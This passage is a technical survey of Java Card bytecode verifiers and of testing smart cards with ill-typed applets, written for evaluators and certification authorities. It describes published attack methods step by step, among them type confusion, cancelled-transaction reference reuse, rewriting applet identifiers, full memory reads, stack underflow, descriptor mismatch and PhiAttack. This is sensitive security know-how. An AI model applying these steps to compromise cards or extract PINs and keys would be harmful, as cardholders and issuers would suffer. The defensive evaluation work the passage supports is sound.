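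### Sending the types with the applet

Another way to save memory is to have the developer's computer work out the types at each branch target and send them with the applet. The chip then only has to check them, which it does in a single pass through the code. At every jump, it compares the types it has worked out so far with the annotation at the jump's target. At each branch target, it continues from the annotated types. The chip never changes the annotations, so they can be stored in permanent memory without wearing it out.

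A false annotation does not help a developer get ill-typed code past the verifier. In the original loyalty method, the correct annotation for instruction 6 gives the stack as Account, which both Gold and Silver satisfy. In the altered method, where a short arrives from instruction 4, an annotation of Account fails at the jump because a short is not an Account. An annotation of ⊤ passes at the jump, but the next instruction, `astore`, fails.

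The disadvantage is the size of the annotations, which with Sun's tool came to 50% of the code size for Leroy's eight packages. For Sun's small sample loyalty applet they were larger than the code, at 218 bytes against 207. Leroy thought compression could hardly bring the average below 20%. The chip needs the annotations only during verification, but it must have room to store them and time to receive them.

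In *Increasing Smart Card Dependability*, Casset and Lanet describe how, at the card maker Gemplus, they put a verifier of this type on a card with 3 kilobytes of RAM. The verifier covered all of Java Card's bytecode except subroutines.

### The standard algorithm in permanent memory

Deville and Grimaud (2002) objected in *Building an "impossible" verifier on a Java Card* that a card using either method refuses valid applets only because the developer did not prepare them with the right tool. They kept the standard algorithm and changed how the card stores its records.

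In permanent memory, changing a bit from 1 to 0 is a relatively quick write, while changing it from 0 to 1 requires an erase, which is slower and causes most of the wear. Deville and Grimaud therefore chose a code for each type so that moving up the lattice only changes 1s to 0s. For example, a byte array is 01000 001000 and a short array is 01000 010000. Keeping only the 1s that both codes share gives 01000 000000, the code for Object, which is the smallest common supertype of the two arrays. A merge is thus a single bitwise AND and never needs an erase. The scheme does not extend to classes that an applet brings with it, but fewer than 1% of the merges they observed were between two classes.

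The verifier also keeps as many records as it can in RAM, and uses a map of the method's jumps to discard those that no remaining path can reach. Their chip had at most 768 bytes of RAM, and in most cases the verifier ran just as well with less than 512. On three applets, loading and verification together took between 3 and 10 seconds, 7 to 18% less than with an annotation-based verifier, mostly because there were no annotations to load. The verifier, an untuned prototype, needed about 30 kilobytes of program code, while a standard Java Card virtual machine took about 20.

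Deville and Grimaud also expected Leroy's transformation to make applets use more variables and therefore more memory. Leroy's measurements suggest otherwise, at least for code from ordinary compilers. Their objection about deployment is stronger, because every developer would have to adopt the extra tool, and an authority that signs applets would have to sign the transformed file.

On a present-day eSIM chip, the simplest choice is probably to run the standard algorithm in RAM and use permanent memory as overflow for large methods, because developers would not need a new tool. The chip would still need the Descriptor, which the IJC format leaves out. Parzian's *Java Card Bytecode Verification* (2015), a thesis written with the chip maker NXP, gives one likely reason for the low demand for on-card verifiers. Chips usually did not run applets from different parties or receive new applets after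 issue.

### What the proofs cover

A verifier is small and has a precise task, which makes it a good subject for machine-checked proof, in which a computer checks every logical step. Klein and Nipkow used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the worklist algorithm is correct under four conditions:

- any two types have a smallest common supertype;
- no chain of ever more general types goes on for ever;
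- giving an instruction more specific types never makes its result less specific;
- no instruction leads outside the method.

Under these conditions, the algorithm accepts every method whose instructions can be given a consistent assignment of types and rejects all others. They then showed that their model of the Java virtual machine meets the conditions, and linked the result to an earlier proof that methods with such an assignment run without type errors.

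The model in that paper left out interfaces, subroutines, exception handling and the distinction between public and private, all of which a card's verifier must handle. Later versions added exceptions, subroutines and arrays. Leroy used another proof assistant, Coq, to prove a similar theorem, that any code his restricted verifier accepts runs without a type error on a model of a defensive virtual machine. His theorem covers only the algorithm, so a programmer can still make a mistake when writing it in C or assembly language.

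Casset and Lanet tried to close this gap by developing their on-card verifier with the B method, in which engineers refine a formal specification into code and prove each step. The proofs revealed 29 errors. Testing found another 23, of which 14 came from turning the written requirements into a formal specification and 9 from the tools that translated the result into C. A review found one more, which affected nearly 12 instructions and came from the written requirements. The proofs could not have caught that error because they only checked the code against the specification. An evaluator who receives a proof should therefore ask who compared the specification with Java Card's real instructions, and how the maker got from the proved version to the code on the chip.

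Proofs about one verifier do not apply to another. According to Thales' *No code checker can't be broken*, Guillaume Bouffard and Julien Lancia exposed a critical vulnerability in the Java Card verifier in 2015, long after these theorems appeared. Proving a whole virtual machine correct is a much larger task.

### What a correct verifier cannot promise

Even a verifier without errors establishes only that an applet uses the system's functions with the right types, not that those functions are safe. Leroy wrote in his survey that most known attacks by applets exploited errors in the libraries and broke no type rule. *Language-based security for mobile code with applications to smart cards* describes a case from 1998 in the Netscape browser. When another computer connected to an applet, the library accepted the connection, then checked whether it was allowed, and closed it if not. The attacker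 supplied a connection object whose close method did nothing, so the connection stayed open after the check had failed. Every instruction in the attacking applet was well typed. On a card, an evaluator has to examine each library function that an applet can call, particularly those the maker wrote in machine code, which the bytecode verifier does not check.

An off-card verifier also relies on export files that match the packages on the card. Suppose an export file declares that a method takes a number, but the method on the card takes a reference. The verifier then accepts an applet that passes a number, and the method on the card treats that number as a reference.

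Finally, verification applies to the code as it was when it was checked. Leroy points out in the same lecture that fault injection can make the processor skip instructions or read zeros from memory. If such a fault made the processor execute the altered version of instruction 3 in the loyalty method, the card would run the program that the verifier rejects. Dubreuil (2016) concludes in *Java Card security, Software and Combined attacks* that verification is not sufficient against such combined attacks or against flaws in the virtual machine itself.

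## Testing a card with ill-typed programs

A verifier may contain errors, someone with loading keys can skip it, and a fault can alter code that has already passed verification. An evaluator therefore also needs to know what a card does when ill-typed code runs on it. Manufacturers seldom document the checks inside their virtual machines, so the practical way to find out is to load ill-typed applets onto a sample card and observe how it responds. This requires a card reader, a PC and a sample that still accepts new applets, but no laboratory equipment.

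### From a wrong type to somebody else's data

Type confusion occurs when the card treats the same memory as two incompatible types. In the simplest case, an applet creates an array of ten bytes and then reads it with the instruction for arrays of shorts, which take two bytes each. The card compares the index with the stored length of 10, so it allows any index from 0 to 9. But element 9 of a short array occupies bytes 18 and 19, which lie past the end of the applet's array at byte 9.

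```
bytes    0 1   2 3   4 5   6 7   8 9 | 10 11  12 13  14 15  16 17  18 19
shorts    0     1     2     3     4  |   5      6      7      8      9
         the applet's own array      |   whatever the card stored next
```

The applet can thus reach 20 bytes, ten of which are not its own. With a 1,000-byte array, it could reach another 1,000 bytes past the end. Those bytes may belong to another applet or hold the card's own bookkeeping data, which is often more useful to an attacker.

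An applet can reach more memory if the card treats an ordinary object as an array. The virtual machine reads an array's length from a fixed position near the start of the array. If one of the object's fields is at that position, the applet can choose the length by writing to the field. Mostowski and Poll describe an attack of this kind by Marc Witteman, which uses an object with a single field containing 32,767. If the card treated this object as an array, the applet would have access to 32 kilobytes of memory. Whether this works depends on how the card arranges objects and arrays in memory.

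Fields can also contain references, which an array instruction reads as plain numbers. On one card, Mostowski and Poll created an object with two fields, a reference and the number 10, and read it as an array of shorts. The card reported a length of 2. The first element was 2,528, the numerical value of the reference, and the second was 10. The applet could also write to the first element, which allowed two further attacks. In reference switching, the applet overwrites one genuine reference with another that points to an object of a different class, so the card misreads that object's fields. In reference spoofing, the applet uses a made-up number as a reference to try to reach arbitrary locations in memory.

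### Three ways to get ill-typed code onto a card

Mostowski and Poll tried these attacks on eight cards from four manufacturers. They named each card by a letter for the manufacturer and digits for the Java Card version, so A 221 is manufacturer A's card for version 2.2.1. Two of the cards, C 211A and C 211B, had on-card bytecode verifiers. The versions ranged from 2.1.1 to 2.2.1 and were already several years old in 2008. The eight cards are a small, non-random sample, so the share that failed doesn't indicate how many cards on sale today would fail. The experiments are more useful for showing which combinations of defences can fail and how.

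The most direct method is to edit a CAP file after the converter has produced it. Replacing one instruction that reads bytes with one that reads shorts is enough to cause the type confusion in the diagram. This method also gives the attacker the most freedom, because an edited file can use numbers directly as references. All six cards that had no verifier installed such files.

The next route uses two applets that communicate through a shareable interface. The attacker converts the applets separately, using different definitions of the interface. A method takes a byte array in the client applet's definition and a short array in the server applet's. Each applet passes verification against its own definition, but when the client calls the method on the card, the server treats the byte array it receives as a short array.

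The firewall stops the server from accessing an array that belongs to the client. So the server first gives the client one of its own byte arrays, and the client passes it back through the mismatched method. Both applets have to cooperate, so the attacker must control both. Mostowski and Poll did not think a hostile client could attack an unsuspecting server this way.

This route worked on five cards. Both cards with verifiers refused to load any code that used shareable interfaces, probably because a verifier that checks one applet at a time cannot detect the mismatch. Card D 211 also refused such code, although it had no verifier, and the researchers could not explain why. Refusing the code blocks the attack, but it also removes a function that the Java Card specification does not describe as optional. On such a card, the airline's loyalty applet could not get the customer's spending total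 from the bank's payment applet.

### The transaction flaw

The remaining route needs no edited file and no second applet. It exploits the transaction mechanism, which lets an applet group several changes to permanent memory so that the card carries out either all of them or none. An applet can also cancel a transaction, and the card must then undo everything done since the transaction began. If any objects were created in that time, the card must free their memory and set every reference to them to null.

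A reference is easy to copy, however, and the card has to find all the copies. On a flawed card, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The applet begins a transaction and creates a short array. It stores the reference both in a field, which is in permanent memory, and in a local variable, which is in RAM.
2. The applet cancels the transaction. The card frees the array and sets the field to null, but overlooks the local variable, which still contains the old reference.
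3. The applet creates a byte array. The card gives it the reference that it has just freed.
4. The local variable, whose type is short array, now refers to the byte array.

The applet can check whether the attack worked by comparing the two references. A power loss during a transaction does not cause the same problem, because the local variable is lost with the rest of the RAM.

This applet is well typed, so any verifier will accept it. Under the specification, the local variable contains null after the transaction ends, and null is a valid value for a short array. The type confusion comes entirely from the card's failure to set the variable to null. Card makers can easily avoid this problem, because the specification allows a card to go mute (stop responding until the next session) when an applet cancels a transaction in which it has created objects.

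The results for all three routes were as follows.

| Card | Edited CAP file | Mismatched interfaces | Cancelled transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 211 | worked | worked | card went mute |
| A 221 | worked | worked | card went mute |
| B 211 | worked | worked | worked |
| B 22 | worked | worked | card cleaned up correctly |
| B 221 | worked | worked | worked |
| C 211A (verifier) | rejected | rejected | worked |
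| C 211B (verifier) | rejected | rejected | card went mute |
| D 211 | worked | rejected | worked |

Four of the eight cards had the flaw, three avoided it by ceasing to respond, and only B 22 cleaned up properly. C 211B was the only card on which Mostowski and Poll could not get any ill-typed code to run, so they learned nothing about its run-time defences. They expected that fault injection could create type confusion, but did not have the equipment to try it.

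An edited CAP file tests whether the card checks types when it loads an applet. Mismatched interfaces test whether any check, on or off the card, compares the definitions that different applets rely on. The transaction attack tests the card's system software, and neither the verification authority nor a signature on the applet can make up for a failure in that software.

### What the ill-typed code could do

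Loading ill-typed code onto a card did not guarantee access to protected data. The next table gives the results for the seven cards that accepted such code. "Harmless" means the attack ran but reached nothing belonging to another applet or to the system. The last column gives the defence that Mostowski and Poll inferred from the card's behaviour.

| Card | Byte array as short array | Object as array | Array as object | Switched references | Changed applet identifiers | Spoofed references | Inferred defence |
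|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 211 | harmless | failed | harmless | failed | failed | failed | bounds check in bytes |
| A 221 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful | failed | bounds check on objects |
| B 211 | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | type check |
| B 22 | failed | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful | failed | bounds check on objects |
| B 221 | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | type check |
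| C 211A | harmful | harmful | harmful | failed | failed | failed | none found |
| D 211 | harmful | harmful | harmful | not tried | not tried | harmful | none found |

Cards B 211 and B 221 accepted ill-typed files but stopped responding whenever an ill-typed instruction ran, so they evidently tracked types during execution. Both also had the transaction flaw, but an attacker could not exploit it because the card stopped as soon as the applet tried to use the confused reference. C 211A had the same flaw, and although it also had a verifier, an applet on it could read other applets' memory. Mostowski and Poll concluded that checking types at run time is probably more robust than verifying them once in advance. The comparison supports their conclusion, but it involves only three cards from two manufacturers, and the cards may have differed in other ways.

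The two A cards ran the confused array code but kept it inside the original array. A 211 read two bytes as one short, as in the diagram, and reported the array's length as the number of bytes, but it threw an exception when the applet tried to go past the halfway point. It seems to have compared the position in bytes with the array's size in bytes, so a ten-byte array gave access to only five shorts. A 221 turned each byte into one short with the same numerical value, as if it stored every byte in two bytes of memory. A ten-byte array then contained ten shorts, so an attacker gained nothing from the confusion.

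C 211A and D 211 had no such protection. On both, the researchers read past the end of a byte array and found large parts of an applet installed later. Witteman's trick of choosing an array's length did not work on any card. A 211, B 211 and B 221 refused to run the code, and on the other four the layout of objects in memory kept the applet from setting the length. On C 211A, however, the fake array's length came from some internal value and was large enough for the applet to reach all the memory after the array.

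Reference spoofing succeeded only on D 211. The applet obtained a value for any number it used as a reference, but the values did not form a recognisable picture of memory. Mostowski and Poll classed the result as dangerous anyway. That seems right, because a scrambled or misunderstood layout may only delay an attacker.

### How the firewall lost the applet identifiers

The firewall stopped some attacks. On A 221 and B 22, an applet could replace one reference with another, but the firewall refused access if the new reference pointed to an object the applet did not own. With one important exception, the applet could therefore damage only its own data.

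The card stores each applet's identifier in a byte array, and a system-owned object has a field that refers to that array. No applet is supposed to be able to change this object. When Mostowski and Poll's applet tried to write to the field normally, the firewall blocked it. When the applet treated the object as an array and wrote to the same place as an array element, both cards allowed it. The applet could then substitute an array with any contents and so rewrite the card's list of applets.

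A terminal selects an applet by its identifier, so a hostile loyalty applet that took over the payment applet's identifier might receive the commands meant for the payment applet. It would not have the bank's keys, but it could collect whatever the terminal sent, perhaps including the customer's PIN.

The evidence suggests that the weakness lies in the firewall's design rather than in poor implementation. In *Java Card Applet Firewall Exploration and Exploitation*, Mostowski and Poll (2008) tested the firewall's rules one by one with well-typed code. They could do so on only five of the cards, because the other three would not load code with shareable interfaces. Four of the five deviated from the specification, mostly in harmless ways such as throwing the wrong kind of exception. The fifth followed it completely, yet was one of the two cards on which an applet could rewrite the identifiers.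 The specification assumes that all code is well typed, so a firewall can comply with every rule without trying to detect an object being treated as an array.

### Reading almost everything on a card with a verifier

A year later, in *Full Memory Read Attack on a Java Card*, Hogenboom and Mostowski attacked a card from the same collection that had both a verifier and the transaction flaw. Only C 211A fits that description. Their applet was ordinary Java Card code, unmodified after compilation, and it passed the card's verifier.

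The applet first used the cancelled transaction to read a byte array as a short array. This let it read past the end of the array, where the card kept records about the applet's arrays. By creating arrays of various sizes and comparing the results, the researchers worked out that each record had five bytes: one for the type, two for the length and two for the address of the array's contents. The type confusion also let the applet write to these records. It changed the address in the record of another of its arrays and then read that array in the normal way, which made the card fetch whatever was at the new address.

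A program on the PC repeated this for every possible address and retrieved about 48 kilobytes. According to its data sheet, the card had only 32 kilobytes of permanent memory, so the applet had probably also read parts of the RAM or the read-only memory. The researchers identified the complete code and data of every applet on the card and could change both.

The firewall did not detect the attack because it checks whether an applet owns a reference. The hostile applet did own the reference to its array, and only the address behind that reference was false. Hogenboom and Mostowski suggest that the card would need to divide memory into segments and check the actual address on every access, as desktop operating systems do. The Java Card standard does not require this, and the earlier experiments had found no sign of it on any of the eight cards.

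The researchers could not repeat the full memory read on the other seven cards, and they credit this mainly to run-time checks. They also point out that most cards in use were closed to new applets and so not at risk. The card that allowed the full read was already an old model, though some version of it was still on sale online. Its record layout was specific to that card, but the researchers thought a different layout would have made the attack harder rather than impossible. If the card had stored the records before an applet's data instead of after it, for example, an attacker could have installed two applets and used one to alter the other's records.

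### Reaching below the stack

Besides arrays and objects, an applet can use the operand stack to reach outside its own memory. When a method starts, the card stores information about the call, such as where to continue when the method ends and which context is active for the firewall. Many virtual machines put this information directly below the method's operand stack. If an instruction takes a value from an empty stack (a stack underflow) and the card does not stop it, the instruction takes part of this information instead.

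A verifier rejects ill-typed code. In *Manipulating the Frame Information With an Underflow Attack* (2013), Faugeron got around off-card verification with mismatched interfaces. The client applet's definition of a method declared an int return value, which takes up two stack entries, but the server applet's version returned nothing. The verifier therefore counted two entries that did not exist when the program ran, and the next instruction reached below the bottom of the stack.

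Mismatched versions of a library had the same effect. The attacker has the applet verified against version 1.0 of the library, then puts version 1.1, with a different return type, on the card. The card checks that the major version numbers match when it loads the applet, and both are 1. Faugeron thinks that rules about versions and imported packages in the maker's guidance can be enough to stop both forms of the attack when only software is involved.

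Some cards check for underflow at run time, but only after each instruction has finished. Faugeron used `dup_x`, which copies up to four entries from the top of the stack and puts the copies back on it. The stack ends up higher than it started, so the check misses the underflow, even though the instruction has read up to eight bytes from below the stack. With a different parameter, it can also overwrite those bytes.

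To interpret the bytes, Faugeron gave the calling method's local variables recognisable values and looked for them. She then loaded two applets with identical code but different identifiers. The eight bytes differed in only one place, which had to be the number of the active context. An applet that replaces this number with that of the runtime environment's privileged context is exempt from the firewall. She reports success on several platforms but doesn't say which or how many. To prevent the attack, a card has to check the stack's limits during an instruction as well as after it.

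By then, Faugeron wrote, most platforms detected the transaction attack. Some makers had also begun to move return addresses, which mark where execution continues after a method ends, to a separate stack that applets were not supposed to reach. Farhadi and Lanet (2016), in *Chronicle of a Java Card death*, tested a 2013 development card with this protection. The card did well at first. It returned an error when a method pushed more values than it had declared, and it did not start a method without enough memory for it. Its references did not reveal where an array's contents were.

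But the card did not check the indexes of local variables. Farhadi and Lanet wrote a method that called itself until the space for method calls was nearly full, and then read local variables at indexes far higher than the method had. One value recurred exactly as often as the method had called itself, as a return address would. They changed one of these values to point to a line of the program that could never run in normal operation, and the line ran. The stacks were nominally separate, but one came directly after the other in memory, and nothing guarded the boundary.

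The same card had weaknesses that no stack design would have prevented. A library function for copying byte arrays accepted other objects in place of an array, and the researchers used it to read a cryptographic key that the card stored unencrypted. They found that several other cards sold online also accepted an ordinary object in place of the array. The card's security certification covered only the chip and its cryptographic library, not the Java Card software that failed. Farhadi and Lanet caution that finished products may differ from development cards, and they expected finished products to encrypt their keys.

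### Interpreting the card's response

An evaluator sees only what the card sends back, and has to infer the defence from that. The experiments suggest the following readings.

| Response | Likely explanation | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| The card refuses to load the applet | It has a verifier, or it bans some feature that the applet uses | Load a well-typed applet with the same feature |
| The session goes mute | The card detected a wrong type or a damaged reference, has a rule about cancelled transactions, or crashed | Find out which instruction caused it |
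| The card reports an exception or error | A check stopped this particular access | Find the last access that still works |
| The applet gets a wrong value, but from its own data | The card does not fully check types, and its memory layout or a bounds check limits the damage | Try other pairs of types, including references |
| The applet gets foreign data | The card has failed to keep applets apart | Find out how much the applet can reach and whether it can write there |

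Silence is the hardest response to interpret. A card that goes mute at the first ill-typed instruction probably checks types. If it goes mute when the applet cancels a transaction, it may only be using an option the specification allows. Card A 221 went mute on a cancelled transaction but ran ill-typed code from edited files. The test applet can distinguish these cases by writing a number to permanent memory before each step and reporting the last one in the next session. The evaluator should also run a well-typed version of the same applet, since a card may go mute for reasons unrelated to types.

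Error codes are not much more specific. Card A 211 returned the general code 6F00 when an applet treated an object as an array, and Farhadi and Lanet's card returned the same code when a method pushed too many values. Where the error occurs is more informative. An exception exactly halfway through an array accessed as the wrong type suggests that the card checks bounds in bytes. If an object is read as an array and its length equals its number of fields, the card probably records the size of objects as well as arrays, and may check it.

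An evaluator should worry more when a card returns a wrong but harmless value than when it refuses. The value shows that ill-typed code runs and that the card's safety depends on details of its memory layout, which another attack may avoid. Cards A 221 and B 22 contained every attempt to misread ordinary objects but then let an applet rewrite the identifiers. Security Explorations' 2025 result for the Giesecke+Devrient chip is similar, since the chip allowed type confusion but resisted the known attack.

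If data seems to belong to another applet, the evaluator can confirm this by installing a second applet with a distinctive pattern in its memory and searching for that pattern. Farhadi and Lanet did this with arrays of known values. They found that an applet could not find its own data but could read the data of applets installed before it. On C 211A and D 211, the readable data belonged to an applet installed later. A test should therefore install the hostile applet both before and after its intended victim.

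Testing should also cover every way of loading an applet onto the card. An evaluator who had loaded only edited CAP files onto C 211A would have seen the verifier reject each one, and might have approved a card on which anyone able to install an applet could access all the others.

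## Testing for programs that pass the verifier and still break isolation

An authority may run Oracle's latest verifier on every applet, sign only those that pass, and still approve one that compromises the card. In the cancelled-transaction attack, the applet was well typed and the bug was in the card's own software. Other published cases have different causes, and the cause determines who has to fix the problem. The applet that broke Kigen's chip never went through a verifier, so that attack is not an example.

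| Cause | What goes wrong | Who has to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the verifier | It omits a check that the type rules or file format require | The verifier's author; authorities then recheck old applets |
| Two readings of one file | The verifier and the card take different meanings from the same bytes | Whichever side departed from the specification |
| False context | The verifier checks the applet against an interface that the card does not have | Whoever chooses the export files |
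| Error in the card's software | The virtual machine or a library function breaks its own specification | The card's maker |

### Two copies that disagree

A CAP file contains some information twice. The Descriptor, which the verifier needs but the card does not, repeats details that the card finds in other parts of the file. The converter writes both copies, so they normally agree, but someone who edits the file can change only one.

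Lancia and Bouffard (2016), in *Java Card Virtual Machine Compromising from a Bytecode Verified Applet*, showed that Oracle's verifier let such a file through. It did not compare the copies, and the card's linker used the one that the verifier had not checked. To see why this is serious, suppose one copy says that a method starts at byte 120 of the code and the other says byte 900. The attack then runs as follows:

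1. The verifier goes to byte 120, finds well-typed code there and accepts the applet.
2. The authority signs the file. The card finds the signature valid, since nobody has altered the file after verification.
3. The card's linker takes the start of the method from the other copy, so calls to the method go to byte 900.
4. When the applet calls the method, the card executes whatever is at that position, which the verifier never examined as the start of a method.

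On a real card, Lancia and Bouffard used the flaw to run machine code from the communication buffer, which holds commands from the terminal. An attacker could therefore send a program to the card as if it were ordinary data. Machine code runs outside the virtual machine, so neither the type rules nor the applet firewall applies to it. Their code ran with the operating system's rights and copied out the card's memory. Thales lists the PIN, the keys that identify a phone to its network and the banking keys for mobile payments among the data an attacker could have obtained this way.

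Oracle corrected the verifier before the two researchers presented their work in November 2015. Accounts differ on whether the correction first appeared in release 3.0.5u1, from August 2015, or in 3.0.5u3. An authority reviewing its old verification reports should therefore treat 3.0.5u3 as the minimum and recheck anything an earlier version approved. It can do this only if it has kept the complete CAP files and the export files.

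The flaw was an error in the verifier, but it also arose because the same file could be read in two ways. Ideally, a file format would store each fact once. Where it doesn't, the verifier should compare every pair of copies and reject the file if any differ. A card maker can also add a simple check by having the linker refuse any method address outside the code it has just loaded. To test both defences, an evaluator can take a valid applet, change one copy of one duplicated item at a time, and give each altered file first to the verifier and then directly to a sample card. The verifier should reject all of them, and the card should at least reject those that point outside the applet.

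Comparing the two copies is more urgent for eSIM applets. GSMA's *Preventing misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) permits changes to an applet after verification if it still satisfies the constraints that the verifier checked. Removing the Descriptor, as the IJC format does, is such a change, and it leaves the profile maker and the chip with only one copy and nothing to compare it to. The hashes that Veneroso recommends confirm that the remaining components are the ones the developer listed, but they would match even if the missing Descriptor had contradicted those components. The last chance to notice a disagreement is therefore when the developer runs the verifier.

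### One jump with two destinations

The verifier and the card can also interpret a file differently when it contains no contradiction. Dubreuil found an example while working at Serma, a French laboratory that evaluates cards. Besides attacks that need a laser, he describes three that use software alone, each exploiting an error in particular virtual machines. Oracle's verifier correctly accepts all three applets.

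One of the three involves the bytecode for a Java `switch` statement, which jumps to one of several destinations depending on a number. The instruction stores each destination as a 16-bit distance from its own position. The specification makes this distance signed, so it can point backwards as well as forwards, but some virtual machines read it as unsigned. They read the bits for −16,384 as 49,152, so the verifier checks a destination 16,384 bytes back while the card jumps 49,152 bytes ahead.

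The two destinations are always 65,536 bytes apart, but the code in one CAP file can take up at most 65,535 bytes. The attacker therefore has to load two files and make the jump from the first land in the second, allowing for any data that the card stores between them.

The verifier has approved the code that execution reaches, but only as part of a different method. In Dubreuil's example, the first method has room for three local variables, while the second declares twenty and writes to number ten. That write is legal in the second method, but when execution enters from the first, the write falls outside the first method's memory. Dubreuil used this to raise the applet's privileges.

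Java's standard compiler never produces a `switch` with a backward jump, so the attacker has to edit the CAP file by hand, and a test suite compiled from Java source will never reveal the error. The evaluator needs tests written directly in bytecode that give every instruction the extreme values of its operands, such as the largest forward and backward jumps. If cards with this error are already in use, the authority can protect them by refusing applets that contain backward `switch` jumps. This should inconvenience few honest developers.

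A maker can create a similar disagreement by adding a simplified check to the card. Security Explorations' *Security Vulnerability Notice SE-2019-01-ORACLE-3* describes one in Oracle's reference implementation. The installer read each method from beginning to end and checked that every jump stayed within the method, but not that it landed at the start of an instruction. Since instructions vary in length, an applet could jump into the middle of one and make the virtual machine execute bytes that the installer had skipped as an operand. Security Explorations combined this flaw with missing checks on local variable indexes to read and write the simulated card's memory.

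The attack shows that a partial check on the card can miss code that the card will run. It is not evidence against Oracle's off-card verifier because, as Security Explorations points out, it did not depend on getting past that tool. Repairing this particular omission in the on-card check takes little memory. One bit per byte of code is enough to mark where instructions begin, so a 400-byte method needs 50 bytes while the card checks it.

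### A correct check against a false description

Mostowski and Poll used mismatched interfaces, and Faugeron used two versions of a library, to make the verifier check an applet against a description that did not match the card. In both cases the attacker controlled the applet.

False export files can also make an honest developer's applet leak its keys. Bouffard, Khefif and colleagues (2013), in *Accessing Secure Information using Export file Fraudulence*, gave the converter export files for a malicious library that appears to the user to behave like the original. The converter replaces names with numbers and identifiers from the export files. When the developer writes a call to the standard cryptographic library, the false file supplies the identifier of the attacker's library, which is already on the card. At run time, the attacker's library passes each request to the real one and keeps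 a copy of every key the applet generates.

No instruction in the developer's applet breaks a type rule, so a better verifier would not help. The attack is hard to carry out, however, because the attacker must install a library on the victim's card and get the developer to use the false export files instead of the ones developers normally take from Oracle's development kit. An authority can detect the substitution by checking the identifiers of the imported packages listed in the finished CAP file against those it expects. It should also obtain export files for a card's own packages from the card's maker, and keep their hashes.

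The simple mismatch between an applet and its library is harder to exploit if the authority verifies all the packages together. KITCTF, a hacking-contest team, ran into this at Real World CTF 2023. The organisers ran Oracle's card simulator with an applet that stored a secret and had no command for reading it back. Contestants could upload their own applets only if Oracle's verifier accepted them. The team considered verifying its applet against one version of a library and running it with another. But the verifier compares the export file with both the applet and the library, so a false file would always fail one of the comparisons.

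The team solved the problem with PhiAttack, which Jean Dubreuil and Guillaume Bouffard had devised. It works because a CAP file refers to another package by an identifier that is unique on the card, while an export file in the format used up to Java Card 3.0.5 refers to it by name, and two packages can have the same name.

The attacker needs four packages. Two of them, A and B, have the same name but different identifiers. Each contains a class called Phi with a method of the same name, but the method in A takes a reference and the method in B takes a number. The third package, the proxy, contains a class that extends the Phi in A. The fourth creates an object of the proxy's class, treats it as a Phi from B and calls the method with a number.

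When the verifier examines the fourth package, it has to decide whether a proxy object really is a Phi from B. The proxy's export file says only that the class extends Phi from a package with the shared name. The fourth package imports just one package of that name, which is B, so the verifier accepts the call. At run time, the card follows the identifiers instead:

```
Verifier:   proxy class → Phi in B   the method takes a number
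Card:       proxy class → Phi in A   the method takes a reference
```

The card therefore runs A's method, which uses the number as a reference. If instead the method in B returns a value and the one in A does not, the fourth package pops a value from an empty stack. If B's class has more methods than A's, the card may look for a method beyond the end of A's method table.

The attacker can imitate a standard package in the same way, for example by supplying a cryptographic package that contains his own class. In principle he could also replace Object, the class that all others descend from, though many cards refuse to load a file that defines it.

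PhiAttack gets ill-typed behaviour past the verifier, but what the attacker can then do depends on the card's run-time defences, as it does with an edited CAP file. In the contest, the verifier accepted the team's files without errors or warnings, and the applet read the secret from the simulator's memory.

Java Card 3.1 introduced a new export file format, version 2.3, which records the identifier and version of every package it mentions. The verifier detects the attack when it is given files in this format. But the 3.1 verifier still accepts files in the older format and only prints a note that a newer one exists. Following the industry's guidance to run the latest verifier is therefore not enough. The authority must also refuse export files older than version 2.3, and if it serves older cards, it first has to obtain new files for their packages. Until then, it can reject any applet whose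 packages include two with the same name, counting those already on the card.

### Errors in the card's own software

Dubreuil's other two software attacks exploit plain mistakes in the card. One concerns a PIN that all the card's applets share. Under GlobalPlatform's rules, any applet may ask the card to check a PIN the user has entered, but only an applet with a special privilege may change the stored PIN or reset the number of tries.

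A maker can build this service by subclassing OwnerPIN, Java Card's standard PIN class, and having the new methods check the caller's privilege first. Dubreuil considers this good programming practice, but the subclass also inherits OwnerPIN's original methods, which don't check privilege because only the owner is meant to call them. His applet obtained a reference to the shared PIN, cast it to OwnerPIN and called the original update method, which changed the PIN on some cards. The airline's loyalty applet could have used the same method on the bank's card to set a new PIN for the customer's payments.

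The firewall should have blocked both the cast and the call to the update method. Its rules let an applet cast another applet's object to a shareable interface but not to an ordinary class such as OwnerPIN. An evaluator can test for such errors by casting every object that the system shares with applets to each public class it might belong to, then calling that class's methods. The maker can reduce the damage from a faulty firewall by keeping the standard PIN object in a private field instead of inheriting from its class, so that no cast gives an applet the unprotected methods.

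The other attack exploits an error in how some virtual machines check, before a method starts, that enough memory remains for its local variables and operand stack. These machines allowed the call even when memory was one stack entry, or two bytes, short. On these cards, the local variables and stacks grow from one end of a memory area, and the records needed to return from each call grow from the other. When the area is full, the extra entry overwrites part of the latest record.

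Dubreuil's applet overwrote the calling method's number of local variables, changing it from nine to three. After the return, the card looked for the method's variables six places further along. The verifier had checked every instruction assuming that each variable stays in place. Now an instruction that copied one number to another put a number into a slot that the method later used as a reference. Another variable occupied the same location as the stored number of the active context, so the applet could change the context the firewall used to identify it. By trying all possible values, it found the runtime environment's privileged context, which gave it access to every object on the card.

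A test that calls methods until memory runs out could easily miss this error, which appears only when the remaining space is exactly one entry too small. The evaluator should repeat the test with different numbers of local variables so that the memory runs out at every possible point. Each attempt should end in an exception, with the caller's variables unchanged.

Mostowski and Poll had found another error of this kind using well-typed code. A terminal can hold several sessions with a card at once, and the specification forbids an applet from using another applet's shareable interface while the other is active in a different session. Card A 221 did not enforce this rule. The two researchers thought this could endanger particular applications but not the card as a whole.

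The contest simulator had a subtler weakness in its array checks. It stored the type of each array and checked it whenever an applet read an element. For short arrays, the check required a short array. For byte arrays, it only excluded arrays of shorts, integers and references, so it accepted an ordinary object as a byte array. KITCTF could then set a false length through one of the object's fields, a trick of Witteman's that had failed on all of Mostowski and Poll's cards. The firewall did not block this because the applet owned the object. A run-time check should specify the type it permits instead of listing types it forbids, and a tester should try each instruction with every kind of object, including those that are not arrays.

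### Looking for errors nobody has thought of

The tests so far check for known mistakes. To find new ones, researchers fuzz programs, giving them large numbers of altered inputs and watching for wrong behaviour. Lancia, then at Thales' evaluation laboratory, and Bouffard, at the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, found the flaw in Oracle's verifier after fuzzing it over the course of a year, according to Thales.

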